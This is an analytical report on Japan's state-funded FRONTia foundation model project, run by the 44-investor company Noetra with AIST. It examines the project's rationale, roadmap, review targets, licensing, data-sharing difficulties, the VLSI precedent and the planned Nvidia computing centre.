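The government wants FRONTia, the domestic model project, to give Japanese robot makers a base that no foreign supplier controls. Noetra, which has 44 Japanese investors, has until the end of fiscal 2030 to finish the model. Japanese companies can already download capable foreign models for free, so the case for the project depends on what those models cannot offer.

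### Four reasons for a domestic model

Officials want a domestic model to protect workplace data, secure the supply of AI, reduce payments to foreign technology companies and save energy. These are stronger reasons to avoid closed commercial models than to avoid *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and adapt.

In its founding plan for the project, NEDO argues that physical AI will have to learn from Japanese industrial data and that companies need a model they can use without exposing that data. But a company can also protect its data by adapting an open-weight model on its own computers. The state is funding an example of this. According to NEDO's *独自映像データを活用した防犯ドメイン特化VLM基盤モデルの研究開発*, the security company Asilla is using its 8 million items of surveillance video showing unusual incidents to train two versions of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from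 China's Alibaba. The smaller version is for local servers, so live footage doesn't have to go to an outside supplier.

A domestic model makes more sense when many companies pool their data. Foreign models were trained mostly on web data, and a company that adapts one with its own records adds only data from its own factories. A Japanese developer could train a model from the start on records of heat, wear and vibration from many factories. A steelmaker might trust that developer with data it would never send to a foreign laboratory. However, many companies are wary of sharing their data, and Shinya Kato points out in IDC's *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026) that they first need rules on where to store it and who can see it.

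The argument about supply is stronger. A company that has downloaded a model keeps it even if a foreign government later bans exports, but it would lose access to newer versions, and AI models go out of date quickly. So far, open foreign models are plentiful. TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reported in August that the Chinese electronics company had released a model for robots. IDC reports that the robot makers Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries committed in July to building on Nvidia's open models, in the same week that Noetra launched its project. All three have also invested in Noetra. Backing both is sensible for them, but it means that Noetra cannot count on its own investors as users.

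NEDO also warns of a growing "digital deficit", the amount by which Japan's payments for foreign digital services exceed its earnings from selling its own abroad. A domestic model would reduce the deficit if companies used it instead of a paid foreign one, but would make little difference where they already use open-weight models, which are usually free. The project will itself send money abroad to buy Nvidia's processors.

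NEDO fears that foreign developers will decide how energy-efficient Japanese AI is. Yet every developer with a large computing bill wants its models to run cheaply, and Japanese companies can make open models smaller themselves. METI hopes AI will help cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 60 million tonnes in 2035. It calculated this by multiplying Japan's 2023 emissions by expected savings of 9.6% in industry, 4% in transport and 6.8% in buildings, derived from International Energy Agency reports. Those savings are from AI in general, whoever makes it, and the formula does not separately account for the electricity that Noetra's model will use.

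The best reason for the project is therefore insurance against losing access to future foreign models, and the second is the chance to train on pooled data. But the project is expensive, with FRONTia's first-year budget more than 3,800 times what one GENIAC developer spent on models that, by METI's account, surpassed GPT-4.

Sakana AI, another Noetra investor, built its current Japanese model, Namazu, on open weights from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to Faisal (2026), in *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model*. It is now training its next model, Sawara, from scratch, which EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Plans Sawara Foundation Model for 2027 Release* (2026) says will give it control over the training data and methods. Sakana's decision to go beyond adapting other companies' models supports the case for training models in Japan, but it also weakens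 the claim that only a national project can do it.

Officials have not always used "domestic" so strictly. Upstage (2025), which makes a Japanese language model with a local partner, says METI and NEDO's list of domestic foundation models is open to adapted models as well as those trained from scratch, provided the developer has a base in Japan. For FRONTia, by contrast, NEDO judged bidders on their experience of training models from scratch.

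### Could a Japanese model compete?

On 30 June, a reporter asked whether a purely Japanese model could compete. Akazawa pointed to AIST's foreign research partners and did not predict that the model would match American and Chinese ones. His answer is consistent with the founding plan, in which NEDO accepts that research by Japanese companies alone might reach its limits.

Yutaka Matsuo, a University of Tokyo professor who chairs the government's expert committee on AI strategy, was also cautious at the project's launch on 16 July. According to GENIAC's report of the event, he said Japan still faced challenges competing with the most advanced models. He saw a better chance in physical AI, which he called "truly a battle we cannot afford to lose". Hironobu Tamba, Noetra's president, promised the world a "third option" besides American and Chinese AI, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！*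 (2026).

METI's first technical goal is for Noetra to build a model whose basic performance is about the same as that of the open models Japanese companies commonly use. If Noetra succeeds, those companies will have a domestic substitute for models they already use, and any advantage will have to come from the later stages.

### From language to physical space

NEC and the other core investors set out Noetra's three-stage roadmap in July. NEDO has set formal goals for the end of the second and third stages.

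1. *Language and reasoning, from fiscal 2026.* The first model is to understand Japanese well, reason logically and follow instructions. Developers usually train such a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, then give it further training in solving problems and carrying out requests. In a warehouse, it could turn "clear the loading bay before the lorry arrives" into a list of tasks in a workable order, but it could not see the bay.

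2. *Images, video and sound, by fiscal 2028.* An "omni-modal" model converts pieces of images and sound into the same kind of numbers it uses for words, so that it can relate one to another. It could find "the dented box" in a camera picture or connect a squealing noise with a worn bearing. NEDO's deadline for this stage is March 2029, and by then companies must also be able to use the model to produce training data for their own models.

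3. *Physical space, by fiscal 2030.* The last model is to take in distance, shape and physical properties as well. It should be able to judge that a tall stack of boxes will tip over if a robot pushes it near the top. Noetra calls this "Real-world Native AI", and NEDO's deadline is March 2031.

The stages of development will overlap. Daisuke Okanohara, who leads model development at Noetra and is also chief executive of the AI company Preferred Networks, told a workshop on 17 July that the project would develop both a "reasoning" foundation model, which works out what to do, and a "generative" one, which produces material such as images. His colleague Yoshihisa Ijiri said that research on generating images would begin alongside the early work, with the final aim of building a *world model*, which represents a physical scene and predicts how it will change. Image generation is connected to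 world models because a model that can generate a realistic video of a falling box has learned something about how boxes fall.

Video reveals little about touch, so METI plans to build datasets on friction and tactile sensations with companies in the GENIAC programme, according to GENIAC. These datasets could be among the project's most valuable products, because foreign developers cannot collect such data from the web.

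### How a large model would help a robot

Noetra's model will be too general, and probably too large, to control a robot's joints directly. Robot developers would instead use it for other tasks, such as generating *synthetic data*, which are computer-generated training examples. Suppose a warehouse has 50 videos of pallets collapsing and needs thousands to train a robot to detect the danger. The model could generate versions with different boxes, lighting and camera angles. Engineers would still have to check them against real pallets, because a robot trained on boxes with unrealistic friction will grip real ones badly.

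Developers can also distil the large model into a much smaller one. The smaller model loses most of the general knowledge but can run on the robot, where it reacts quickly and keeps working if the network fails. On-board memory is a constraint. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* reported in December that Multiverse Computing had shrunk π0.5, a robot model from the American company Physical Intelligence, by 60%. The smaller version ran on an on-board computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, which was too little for the original. It scored 30.8% on one public test, compared with the original's 20.5%, though neither score is high. Japanese companies could use such methods on foreign models too, without waiting for Noetra.

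A world model would let a robot predict the results of its actions before taking them. Before pulling a carton from the bottom of a stack, for example, the robot's software could compare several movements and reject those that would bring the stack down. Developers could also train a robot inside the predicted scenes, as pilots train in a simulator.

The main problem is that the model may come too late for robot developers. It need not produce synthetic data until March 2029 or handle physical properties until March 2031, which is after the target date for Japan's first 350,000 AI robots. The startup Atom plans to finish its state-supported robot model in September 2029. Developers like Atom have to choose another base model now, and changing it later would mean retraining and retesting their robots, so some will probably stay with foreign models even if Noetra's is eventually as good.

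### No Noetra model by early December 2026

Noetra had not released a model by early December 2026. It has until March 2027, but the schedule is tight because NEDO expected to sign the contract in late August, about seven months before the deadline. Ijiri described building the organisation as a priority for the year, with about 100 engineers and researchers planned for Noetra's side of the project.

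Preferred Networks announced in *PFN to Participate in Noetra's Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model Project* (2026) that it would lend Noetra engineers who had built its PLaMo models, including the head of that work. Noetra will use computers that other providers run in Japan until its own computing centre opens in June 2028. The omni-modal model is due about nine months later, so if construction slips by half a year, the model will have to rely mostly on the other providers' computers.

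On 28 September the National Institute of Informatics published three language models, the largest with about 33 billion parameters (春夏冬, 2026, *国産LLM「LLM-jp-4.1」公開 商用可のApache 2.0で8B・32B・33Bの3モデル ツール呼び出しに対応*). On 13 October SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions opened a free trial of six AI models (林, 2026, *国産AI「Sarashina」が無料で試せるWebサイト、ソフトバンク子会社が公開 6つのAIモデルが呼び出せるAPIも*). Neither release is part of FRONTia, but both raise the standard for Noetra's first model, because companies that want a Japanese language model can already get one.

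### Quarterly checks, stage gates and changing benchmarks

METI's evaluation scenario of 13 April plans two kinds of review. Experts will hold quarterly check-ins to look at progress, risks and developments abroad, and can adjust the work. At stage gates, they will judge results and value for money before the project gets its next funds. METI wants a gate every six months, one to approve the request for next year's budget and another to approve the payment. It intends to publish the results, except for confidential parts.

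NEDO's founding plan and call for bids describe one stage gate a year, starting in fiscal 2026. METI's two budget decisions may together make up this annual review, but neither body explains the difference between the schedules. If a model performs poorly in April, a decision might come in the autumn under METI's schedule but not until the following March under NEDO's. NEDO also plans broader evaluations in fiscal 2028 and 2030.

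NEDO can change the work, cut the budget or stop the project after a gate review, and its first contract runs only to March 2028. It also wants the gate committee to test the model whose weights Noetra supplies to users, so an impressive private demonstration should not be enough to pass.

The reviewers will use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. For now NEDO has in mind existing tests of knowledge, logic and reasoning about images and other data. It found no established test for models that combine many types of data, so METI's governing board and NEDO's experts will revise the benchmarks every year. Regular revision is reasonable because AI developers often master a test within a year or two, after which it no longer distinguishes good models from average ones. But revision also makes it easier to drop a test on which the model does badly. Publishing each year's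 tests and pass marks before training begins, and keeping a few old tests for comparison, would reduce that risk.

### Would the targets reveal a failure?

METI's scenario includes these measures and targets.

| Measure | Target | Fiscal year |
|---|---|---|
| Models with weights supplied to users | At least one a year | 2026 to 2030 |
| Research papers accepted at leading conferences | 30, then 60 | 2026, then 2028 |
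| Benchmark performance, including energy efficiency | To be decided | 2026 and 2028 |
| Related private investment by the project's members | No figure yet | 2026, 2028 and 2030 |
| State-supported physical AI companies that use the model | At least 80% | 2030 |

The most important row has no numbers because METI left the 2026 performance level to the committee that chose the winner, and the 2028 level to later reviewers. Bidders had to propose measurable goals and justify them, so Noetra presumably has some, but NEDO's public summary of Noetra's bid does not list any. By contrast, NEDO has published targets for a much smaller project, Atom's robot model, so anyone will be able to check whether Atom meets them. They include success rates of 75% and 60% for a test version in August 2027, as well as the final targets for 2029.

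Noetra could meet the target of one model a year with mediocre models, so only a severe failure would cause it to miss the target. The targets for accepted papers measure the quality of the joint research, which may be excellent even if the model is poor. They also look hasty, because researchers who started in the summer would have to finish their work and have 30 papers accepted by March 2027. METI specifies three papers per theme for both targets, which implies ten themes at first and twenty later, although FRONTia's research programme has five areas.

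The 80% target is less demanding than it sounds, because it covers only companies that already receive a certain amount of state support. NEDO's *ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ロボット基盤モデルの研究開発（GENIAC） 実施予定先一覧* lists companies that might be covered, including Atom, Telexistence, the telecoms company KDDI and Hitachi Construction Machinery, as well as SB Intuitions and Preferred Networks, which have close ties to Noetra. METI counts a company as a user if it develops something with synthetic data from the model or builds a specialised model on it. A company that did most of its work with Qwen and generated some extra images with Noetra's model could therefore count. The government could also raise the share of users by requiring grant recipients to use the model.

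These measures would probably show if the project failed to deliver a model, but they might not show if it delivered one that few companies would choose for themselves. It would help to also report how many companies use the model without a subsidy and how it compares with the best open-weight models on the day of its release. The date matters because a model that equals the open models of spring 2026 could be a year behind when it appears in March 2027.

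Stopping the project will also become harder. NEDO required each bidder to cover all the work in one proposal and chose a single team, so the reviewers cannot move the money to a rival already working on the same task. The first gate is due by March 2027, and construction of the computing centre is due to start in April. Once construction starts, ending the project would leave the government with an unfinished centre or one that needed a new purpose.

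### Who may use the weights

Noetra is to supply the weights within Japan during the project, so companies should not have to wait until 2031 for them. The core investors were slightly less definite in July, writing that they would release models in stages, depending on research progress and practical use.

NEDO will own the intellectual property from Noetra's side of the project. Under a law modelled on the American Bayh–Dole Act, Japanese contractors can normally keep the rights to inventions from state-commissioned research. NEDO made an exception because it wants the model to serve as infrastructure for many companies instead of giving one company a monopoly. The normal rule applies to AIST's side, where NEDO thinks researchers will put their results to use faster if they own them.

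Neither NEDO nor Noetra has published a licence for the model, so it is unclear whether a foreign company's Japanese subsidiary would qualify to use it, or whether users will have to pay. Exports are particularly difficult because Japan's foreign trade law requires a permit to transfer certain technologies abroad, even by email, and NEDO warned bidders that the law could apply to their results. A Japanese robot in a German warehouse, for example, might contain a small model distilled from Noetra's. Akazawa expects some users to do business overseas, so the licence will have to cover such cases, or the model could hinder the exports it is meant to encourage.

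The National Institute of Informatics licenses its new models under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone in the world use them, change them and sell products based on them. This openness attracts outside developers who find faults and write useful software. A release limited to Japan would keep foreign competitors from benefiting from Japanese factory data, and companies may refuse to contribute their data without that protection. But Noetra would then have fewer users to learn from than Alibaba or Nvidia.

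### The AI Robot Association's separate model

The AI Robot Association (AIRoA) is due to release the test version of its robot foundation model as open source around June 2027 and then update it regularly, according to the government's policy package for the May meeting. Robot developers should therefore be able to try AIRoA's model almost two years before Noetra's omni-modal model is due.

AIRoA's strategy depends on collecting a large amount of data. In its 2025 project plan, it aimed to record 100,000 hours of robot movements with at least 35 standard machines, ten times the 10,000 hours it attributed to π0, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence. With 35 machines, each would have to record about 2,860 hours, or almost a year of eight-hour days with no days off. Research groups would compete to find the best way to train a model on the recordings, and AIRoA also wanted to train more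 than 70 specialists.

The association has since become more ambitious. In a job advertisement, AIRoA states a goal of one million hours of humanoid operation and funding of 20.5 billion yen from NEDO. The original 35 machines would need more than three years of recording day and night to reach that goal, so AIRoA will need far more robots or a great deal of data from other companies. It has taken a step towards the latter by releasing a common interface for data collection with Toyota and AIST. Laboratories that use it record movements in the same way, so AIRoA can combine their data without converting each set first.

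More hours of robot recordings will not automatically produce a better model. A thousand hours of a robot moving identical boxes may be less useful for training than a hundred hours of one working in untidy shops, and recordings from one type of arm may not suit another. AIRoA planned to test its work in construction and logistics, and those tests should show whether the data is varied enough.

It is also slightly unclear how open the model will be. The government promises an open-source test version, while AIRoA's 2025 plan was "freemium", which usually means a free basic version and conditions or charges for the rest. The ministries want AIRoA to draw on the domestic multimodal model later, but Noetra's first model will mainly handle language, and a robot model needs vision. So AIRoA will probably have to build its 2027 version on something else, quite possibly a foreign open-weight model.

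## Noetra, its 44 investors and the institute AIST

Four large Japanese companies led the founding of Noetra in time to bid for the state's model project. On 12 April 2026, ten days before the bidding closed, Jiji Press' *SoftBank, Others Set Up New Firm to Develop High-Performance AI* named them as the telecoms operator SoftBank, the computer company NEC, the electronics maker Sony and the carmaker Honda. The new company's first name translates as "Japan AI Foundation Model Development", but it had become Noetra by the time the government announced the winning bid on 30 June.

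### What the founders want from the model

SoftBank and NEC were to develop the model, and Honda would be the first to use it, in self-driving cars, according to SiliconANGLE's *Japanese tech giants launch joint venture targeting physical AI for robots* (2026), which relied on Nikkei Asia's reporting. Sony was interested in robots. Honda's cars would not count toward the target of 10 million robots. GMT8 Press' *SoftBank, NEC, Honda, and Sony jointly establish a new artificial intelligence company* (2026) also listed games and semiconductors as planned uses.

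The four chief executives were vaguer when they launched the project with Noetra in July, but their statements still show different interests. In the joint release from NEC and its partners, NEC's Takayuki Morita wrote of building specialised models on top of Noetra's. Sony's Hiroki Totoki wanted to apply what the company learns to entertainment and semiconductors, and Honda's Toshihiro Mibe mentioned vehicles and robots. Junichi Miyakawa promised that SoftBank would provide AI infrastructure, which could make it a supplier to Noetra as well as one of its owners. Joint ventures commonly buy from their owners, but because public money is involved, NEDO will have to make sure Noetra does not overpay SoftBank.

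The list of successful bidders from METI's agency NEDO contains only Noetra and AIST and does not show how many other teams applied. A serious rival would have been hard to assemble because NEDO wanted bidders with experience of training models from scratch. Few Japanese companies have that experience, and many of those that develop language models are now Noetra investors: SoftBank, NEC, Preferred Networks, Sakana AI, Fujitsu and Rakuten. The clearest exception is the telecoms company NTT, which makes the tsuzumi language models. Bringing so many of these companies together makes good use of scarce engineers, but it leaves the project's reviewers with few Japanese teams to compare Noetra with.

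### The owners

In April the four founders each held more than 10% of the company, according to Jiji Press, and several other companies were negotiating for smaller stakes. Together the four therefore held over 40%, although later investors may have diluted their shares. Japanese company law requires a two-thirds majority for major changes, such as a merger or new articles of association, so the founders can block these by voting together if they still hold more than a third of the votes. The July release gives neither shareholdings nor the sums invested, so it is unclear how much private investors have contributed alongside the state.

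Noetra has 44 investors, including the four founders. Stan (2026), in *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan*, mistakenly counted 44 investors besides the founders. The release lists 42 of the 44 by name.

| Industry | Named investors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics, electrical equipment and instruments | Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, Murata, Oki, Omron, Sharp, Shimadzu, Sony, Tokyo Electron, Toshiba | 10 |
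| Computing, telecoms and AI | Fujitsu, KDDI Research, Matsuo Institute, NEC, Preferred Networks, Rakuten, Sakana AI, SoftBank | 8 |
| Robots, machine tools and heavy machinery | DMG Mori, Fanuc, Kawasaki Heavy Industries, Okuma, Yamazaki Mazak, Yaskawa | 6 |
| Banking and insurance | Mitsui Sumitomo Insurance, Mizuho Bank, MUFG Bank, Nippon Life, Sumitomo Life, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking | 6 |
| Steel, chemicals and medicines | Asahi Kasei, Daiichi Sankyo, JFE Steel, Kobe Steel, Nippon Steel | 5 |
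| Other manufacturing | Daikin (air conditioning), Honda (vehicles), Toppan (printing) | 3 |
| Construction | Daiwa House, Kajima | 2 |
| Energy and logistics | JERA, SG Holdings | 2 |

Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is "Noetra," the 44-Company Alliance Led by SoftBank?*, cites reports that the investors are roughly 28 manufacturers and 16 other companies. If NEC and Fujitsu count as manufacturers, 26 of the 42 named investors are manufacturers and 16 are not, so the two unnamed investors are probably manufacturers too.

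Noetra's investors are better suited to a model for factories than to one for all 18 fields in the robot strategy. None of the named investors is mainly a care provider, hospital operator, farm business or chain of physical shops, although the government has set large robot targets for care and retail. At the July launch, Akazawa said that Japan's ageing society, its disasters and the decommissioning of the Fukushima nuclear plant give it valuable data, according to GENIAC (2026). Hitachi and Toshiba have worked at Fukushima and may hold some of that data. Noetra will have to get records of care work from outside its named shareholders. Toyota, Japan's largest carmaker, is not a named investor, but it works with AIST and AIRoA to collect robot data.

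### Who runs Noetra and who does the work

Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, left SoftBank to run the company. He had led development of SoftBank's Sarashina models, according to IDC. Stan reported that Tamba told Reuters Noetra was a "last chance" for Japan to matter in the coming wave of AI. As the head of a state-funded company, he has good reason to describe its work as indispensable.

Daisuke Okanohara of Preferred Networks has the main technical role. He leads model development at Noetra and directs one of AIST's research areas. Preferred Networks has experience with machines as well as language, having sold a small mobile robot called Kachaka and built control systems for oil refineries. Having Okanohara in both organizations should help research results reach the developers quickly, but it also makes Noetra heavily dependent on someone who has another company to run.

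IDC considers the project technically sound because it has people who have built foundation models from scratch. That assessment is reasonable for the first stage, a language model. The later stages require a model of the physical world, and neither Sarashina nor PLaMo shows that its developers can build one.

Much of Noetra's staff is seconded from its founders, as well as from AIST, Preferred Networks and other organisations. In Japan, seconded engineers usually stay employed by their home company and return to it later. Noetra gets experienced people without outbidding foreign laboratories for them, and the companies get back engineers who have worked on the model. But an engineer who expects to return to NEC or Honda may find it awkward to reject a feature that company wants, and Noetra could lose much of its expertise when the secondments end.

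The planned staff of about 100 matches press reports from April. Yoshihisa Ijiri of Noetra told a workshop on 17 July that the company would first take on a large group for training and development, then divide them among four departments for language models, omni-modal models, world models and strategic research (GENIAC, 2026).

### AIST's research and its foreign partners

Noetra's half of the project is the "development track", and AIST's longer-range research is the "exploratory track". If AIST's researchers found a way for a model to learn a new task from 50 examples instead of 5,000, for example, Noetra could build the method into its next yearly release, and its engineers could tell AIST where the method fails in a large model.

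The exploratory track has five areas, each with its own director.

| Area | Director | Research aims |
|---|---|---|
| Principles and efficiency | Daisuke Okanohara, Preferred Networks | Understand how models work inside; let them learn from little data and keep learning over time |
| Vision and 3D | Yoshihisa Ijiri, Noetra | Generate images and video that obey physics; model how people handle objects |
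| Speech and audio | Shinji Watanabe, Carnegie Mellon University | Combine speech, background sound, music and signals from the body |
| Robots and digital twins (computer copies of real places or machines) | Yukiyasu Domae, AIST | Let robots work with people, share skills between different machines and adapt to change |
| Agents (AI that carries out tasks in several steps) | Graham Neubig, Carnegie Mellon University | Make large groups of agents cooperate; recognise needs that people have not expressed |

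In the near term, Noetra should benefit most from the first two areas. The first could reduce how much workplace data it needs, and the second is directly relevant to its planned world model. The robotics area is closer to AIRoA's work. Domae's team wants to build a "collaborative" vision-language-action model, a type of robot foundation model. If his team and AIRoA do not coordinate, the state could pay twice for similar research.

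台灣產經新聞網 reported that AIST has 13 partner institutions in Japan and abroad, including Cambridge, Oxford and the Institute of Science Tokyo, but did not say which subject each would cover. The American connection is the clearest, since Watanabe and Neubig both teach at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, though they could direct research without the university itself being a partner.

The Canadian and French partners that Akazawa promised in June are harder to identify. Yoshua Bengio, founder of the Mila institute in Montreal, and Yann LeCun, a French-born professor at New York University and co-founder of the company AMI Labs, sent video messages to the July launch. Both praised Japan's strengths in robotics and manufacturing, but their support alone does not make their organisations partners.

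### The data bargain

Noetra plans to improve its model every fiscal year with data from manufacturers and other companies, Jiji Press reported in June. The investors hold a great deal of such data, but many compete with one another. They include three machine-tool makers, three steel companies, three of Japan's largest banks and several makers of industrial robots.

The machine-tool makers DMG Mori, Okuma and Yamazaki Mazak show why the exchange is attractive but difficult. A cutting tool vibrates differently as it wears out, so a model trained on enough vibration recordings could warn an operator before the tool spoils a part. Recordings from all three makers would cover more machines, metals and faults than recordings from one, but they could also reveal how often each maker's machines break down. Many machines are in customers' factories, and a customer may not want anyone to learn what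 it produces or how fast. Sharing a recording may therefore require permission from both the maker and the customer.

The public statements from July leave most of IDC's questions about storage and access unanswered. On storage, Miyakawa wants companies to be able to use their data securely within Japan, and he expects Noetra to play a central role in this. The joint release has no rules on who may open the data, how long Noetra may keep it or what happens if an investor leaves. METI introduced partner companies for training data at the launch, but its published account of the event gives no terms.

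NEDO's ownership of the model does not by itself transfer a company's original recordings to the state. IDC describes the overall aim as keeping both the field data and the models in Japanese hands, but this does not specify who in Japan holds the data.

Even if the recordings stay private, a trained model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data, and Noetra has to supply the model's weights widely within Japan. A competitor could download the model and prompt it for traces of a rival's process. Removing one company's contribution from a finished model is also difficult, so an investor that changes its mind may have to wait for Noetra to train a new one. Companies could reduce these risks by masking confidential details, or by training part of the model on their own computers and sending back only the changes to its weights. But masking can remove the details that make a recording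 useful, and the weight changes can still leak some information.

Rewarding investors for sharing data is the hardest part to arrange, because an investor that keeps its data to itself can get nearly the same model as one that shares everything. The contracts that METI's officials favour could reward contributors with payment, earlier access to the model or help from Noetra's engineers in adapting it. But early access would weaken the government's promise of a common base for Japanese industry. In the bid summary that METI's agency NEDO published, Noetra and AIST also promise to share research findings quickly online, and contributors will want to check those findings for secrets first.

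In the July release, none of the chief executives of the four founders promised to hand over specific data. They may have done so privately, and a press release is an unlikely place for such terms. Noetra has some time, because its first model will deal mainly with language and needs little factory data. A shortage of factory data would become serious with the omni-modal model, due by March 2029. The state's separate data projects could help by then. At the July workshop, 22 companies from GENIAC's data programmes presented their work.

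### A model that is "optimal for no one"

Shinya Kato, the IDC analyst who wrote about the data rules, warned that even investors willing to share data might demand priority for their own products or industries in return. Noetra could then end up with a model that was "optimal for no one". A robot maker like Fanuc might want precise control of an arm, while a builder like Kajima might want a model that can cope with mud and half-finished stairs, and a bank needs neither. Noetra has a limited number of engineers and processors, so work for one investor delays work for another. Kato would judge Noetra's discipline by what it decides to leave out of its first model.

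The best defence is that companies are supposed to adapt the general model to particular jobs. Kajima doesn't need Noetra to build a model for construction sites if the general one handles spatial reasoning well enough for Kajima or a supplier to adapt it. The investors also lack formal control over the project's goals, which METI's governing board sets. But the state also wants many things, including Japanese conversation, care robots and lower carbon emissions, so its control doesn't guarantee a narrow plan.

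METI had partly addressed the issue before Kato raised it. Takuya Watanabe, who directs METI's AI industry office, told the July workshop that the project should meet the needs of Japanese companies. He also said it should adapt as technology changes and let its researchers concentrate on research. These principles are reasonable but do not determine whose needs come first when companies want different things.

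### A precedent from the chip industry

Japan has brought rivals together before, most famously in the VLSI project of 1976 to 1980. VLSI, or "very large-scale integration", means putting a great many circuits on one chip. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry, METI's forerunner, feared that IBM's next computers would leave Japanese makers behind, so it recruited Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. All five are now Noetra investors.

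| | VLSI project | Noetra and AIST |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 5 makers of computers and chips | 44 investors, from steelmakers to insurers |
| Joint staff | About 100 researchers | About 100 planned for Noetra's side in fiscal 2026 |
| State money | About 30 billion yen in four years | 387.3 billion yen budgeted for the first year |
| What companies contribute | Researchers, money and knowledge of chipmaking | Engineers, money and, if they agree, workplace data |
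| Main users of the results | The five companies, in products they already sold | Any Japanese company that chooses the model |

Yasuo Tarui, who ran the joint laboratory, came from a state institute that is now part of AIST. To manage the rivalry, he limited the shared work to problems that all five companies had and that did not involve their product designs, such as drawing finer lines on silicon and improving the wafers. The companies used most of the project's money to develop their own chips elsewhere. The project produced around 1,000 patents and helped Japanese suppliers of chipmaking equipment. By the mid-1980s, Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips, although their own heavy investment and a separate programme at the national telephone company also contributed.

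Tarui's rule would suit Noetra, which could share the general model and leave products to the companies. But Noetra's 44 investors have less in common than the five chipmakers, who wanted much the same thing and could share a method without showing each other their factories' records. The most valuable thing Noetra's investors can share is their own records, which they want to keep private.

The ministry's next big computing project, the Fifth Generation project, was less successful. It spent more than 50 billion yen from 1982 to 1992 on computers for logical reasoning. Its researchers built working machines, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that few customers needed specialized ones. Noetra could also struggle to find customers because free foreign models are available, even if its investors cooperate perfectly.

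### Noetra since July

IDC described two opposite reactions to the launch. Some praised it as an all-Japanese achievement, while others dismissed the project as dependence on one foreign supplier, Nvidia. Kato thought both reactions missed the question of whether the companies could work together to produce something usable. Hamamoto, a Japanese business consultant, also supported the idea of a common base but warned that having so many participants could slow decisions.

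Sakana AI, one of the investors, began work on its own model, Sawara, in November. Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, told TechCrunch that physical AI and manufacturing were part of the long-term vision for Sawara, as Faisal reported. Sakana wants to release a smaller version in early 2027, around the deadline for Noetra's first model. The company can support Noetra while building its own model, as Preferred Networks does with PLaMo, but it will compete with Noetra for customers and for the few people in Japan who know how to train a large model. If Sawara appears first and runs on a factory's own computers, as Sakana intends, manufacturers could try it with their confidential data without sharing that data with competitors.

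## The Nvidia computing centre and dependence on foreign technology

Noetra plans to train its later models in a new computing centre in Japan, with processors, networking and much of the software from the American company Nvidia. The two companies announced the centre on 16 July 2026, the day METI launched FRONTia. The centre would give Japan far more computing power for AI than it has now, but would make the country's main domestic model dependent on one foreign supplier.

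### What the companies have published

Nvidia (2026) lists 27,500 Rubin GPUs and 13,750 Vera CPUs for the centre. The GPUs do the training calculations, while the CPUs prepare the data and coordinate the work. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* puts the total at 382 racks. Nvidia's network equipment will connect the racks so they can train one model together. The site is to have 140 megawatts of capacity. Construction should begin in April 2027 and operation in June 2028, according to the joint release from NEC and its partners.

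The companies have not named a site. Hamamoto points to Sakai, near Osaka, where SoftBank bought a former liquid-crystal panel factory and converted it into a data centre. SoftBank's *Delivering Next-generation Social Infrastructure to Support a Society that Coexists with AI* includes a 140-megawatt AI data centre at Sakai with a target speed of 110 exaFLOPS, or 110 billion billion calculations a second. Divided among 27,500 GPUs, that is exactly 4 million billion each, a plausible speed for a Rubin in 16-bit arithmetic. SoftBank wants to open Sakai in fiscal 2027, which ends three months before Noetra's date. Sakai is likely but unconfirmed, as SoftBank doesn't mention Noetra in its plan for the site.

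Nvidia says Noetra is establishing the centre, but neither company has said who will own the building and machines or where the electricity will come from. If the centre is at Sakai, Noetra may become a tenant of one of its shareholders. The centre would use about 1.2 billion kilowatt-hours a year at full power, which would cost roughly 25 billion yen at an assumed price of 20 yen per kilowatt-hour.

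The equipment's price has not been published either. If a rack costs $5 million to $7 million, 382 racks would cost $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion, excluding the building. FRONTia's first-year budget of 387.3 billion yen, about $2.4 billion, is in the same range, though it also has to cover research and staff. IDC expects most of that budget to go on infrastructure and calculates that it exceeds half of Japan's 2025 AI infrastructure market.

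*Japan to buy Nvidia Rubin chips to build an AI for robots* (2026) presents Japan as the buyer. The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots* objects that a company setting up a centre with Nvidia is different from a government buying hardware, and that the difference affects who bears the risk. It is unclear how the state and Noetra's investors would share the losses if the centre opens late or costs more than planned.

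### Large for Japan, modest beside American plans

IDC puts the centre's theoretical speed at at least 30 times that of ABCI 3.0, AIST's machine and Japan's leading AI computer. The comparison is for 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster than 16-bit but less precise, though precise enough for much of AI training.

By international standards, the centre is medium-sized. The largest American AI sites already have around 1,000 megawatts, about seven times as much. In August, Nvidia (2026) announced that a campus in Ohio would eventually supply OpenAI with 8,000 megawatts of computing, 57 times Noetra's capacity. Hong, a reporter for the Korean outlet DigitalToday, wrote that Google's cloud customers would be able to use up to 80,000 Rubin GPUs at a single site. According to Converge Digest, the British company Nscale plans to install over 30,000 Rubins for Microsoft at a Norwegian data centre in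 2027, which is more than Noetra is due to receive, and sooner.

Noetra could nevertheless train a very large model. A rough estimate for a 90-day run starts from ABCI 3.0, which has 6,128 of Nvidia's older H200 GPUs. Each has a theoretical 8-bit speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second, which makes 1.2 × 10¹⁹ for the whole machine and 3.6 × 10²⁰ for one 30 times as fast. Suppose that one run occupies the entire centre and reaches 35% of this speed, because GPUs lose time waiting for data from one another. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so the run would perform

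3.6 × 10²⁰ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 10²⁷ calculations.

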